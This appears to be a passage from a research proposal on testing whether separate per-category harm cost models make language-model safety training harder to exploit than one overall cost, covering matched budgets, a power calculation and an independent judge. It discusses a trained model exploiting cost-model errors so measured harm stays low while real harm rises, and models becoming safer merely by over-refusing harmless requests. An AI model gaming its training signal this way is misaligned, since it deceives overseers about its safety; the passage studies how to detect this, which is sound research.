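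All versions should learn from the same responses and use the same amount of annotators' time. If the category costs need new comparisons for each harm, the overall cost should get an equal number. Using a shared network with either one output or 14 would keep the computing power nearly equal. The researchers should also make the same number of attempts to tune each version, since 14 multipliers offer more settings to adjust.

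Category limits are stricter than one overall limit at the same threshold, so they could make a model safer simply by making it more cautious. To rule this out, researchers could train both kinds of model at several thresholds and compare those that are equally helpful and refuse harmless requests equally often.

The judge should be a group of people, or a model trained on different data and from a different starting network than the cost models. It would have to score responses at several points during training to detect exploitation. If the judged harm rose while the measured cost stayed below its limit, that would be a clear sign of exploitation. One harm category should also be left out of the cost models' labels but included in the judge's tests, to show what happens to harms that nobody listed.

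An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in one category's rate of harmful responses would require about 435 prompts per model, or about 6,100 for 14 categories. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with several random seeds. A cheaper first version could follow Coste and colleagues and treat a large model's scores as the true harm in each category, but it would miss any errors that the large model shares with the cost models.

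If separate costs were safer than a single cost with the same category limits, that would support the claim that finer costs leave fewer errors to exploit. If the single cost did equally well, developers could still benefit from separate limits but would need only one cost model to enforce them.
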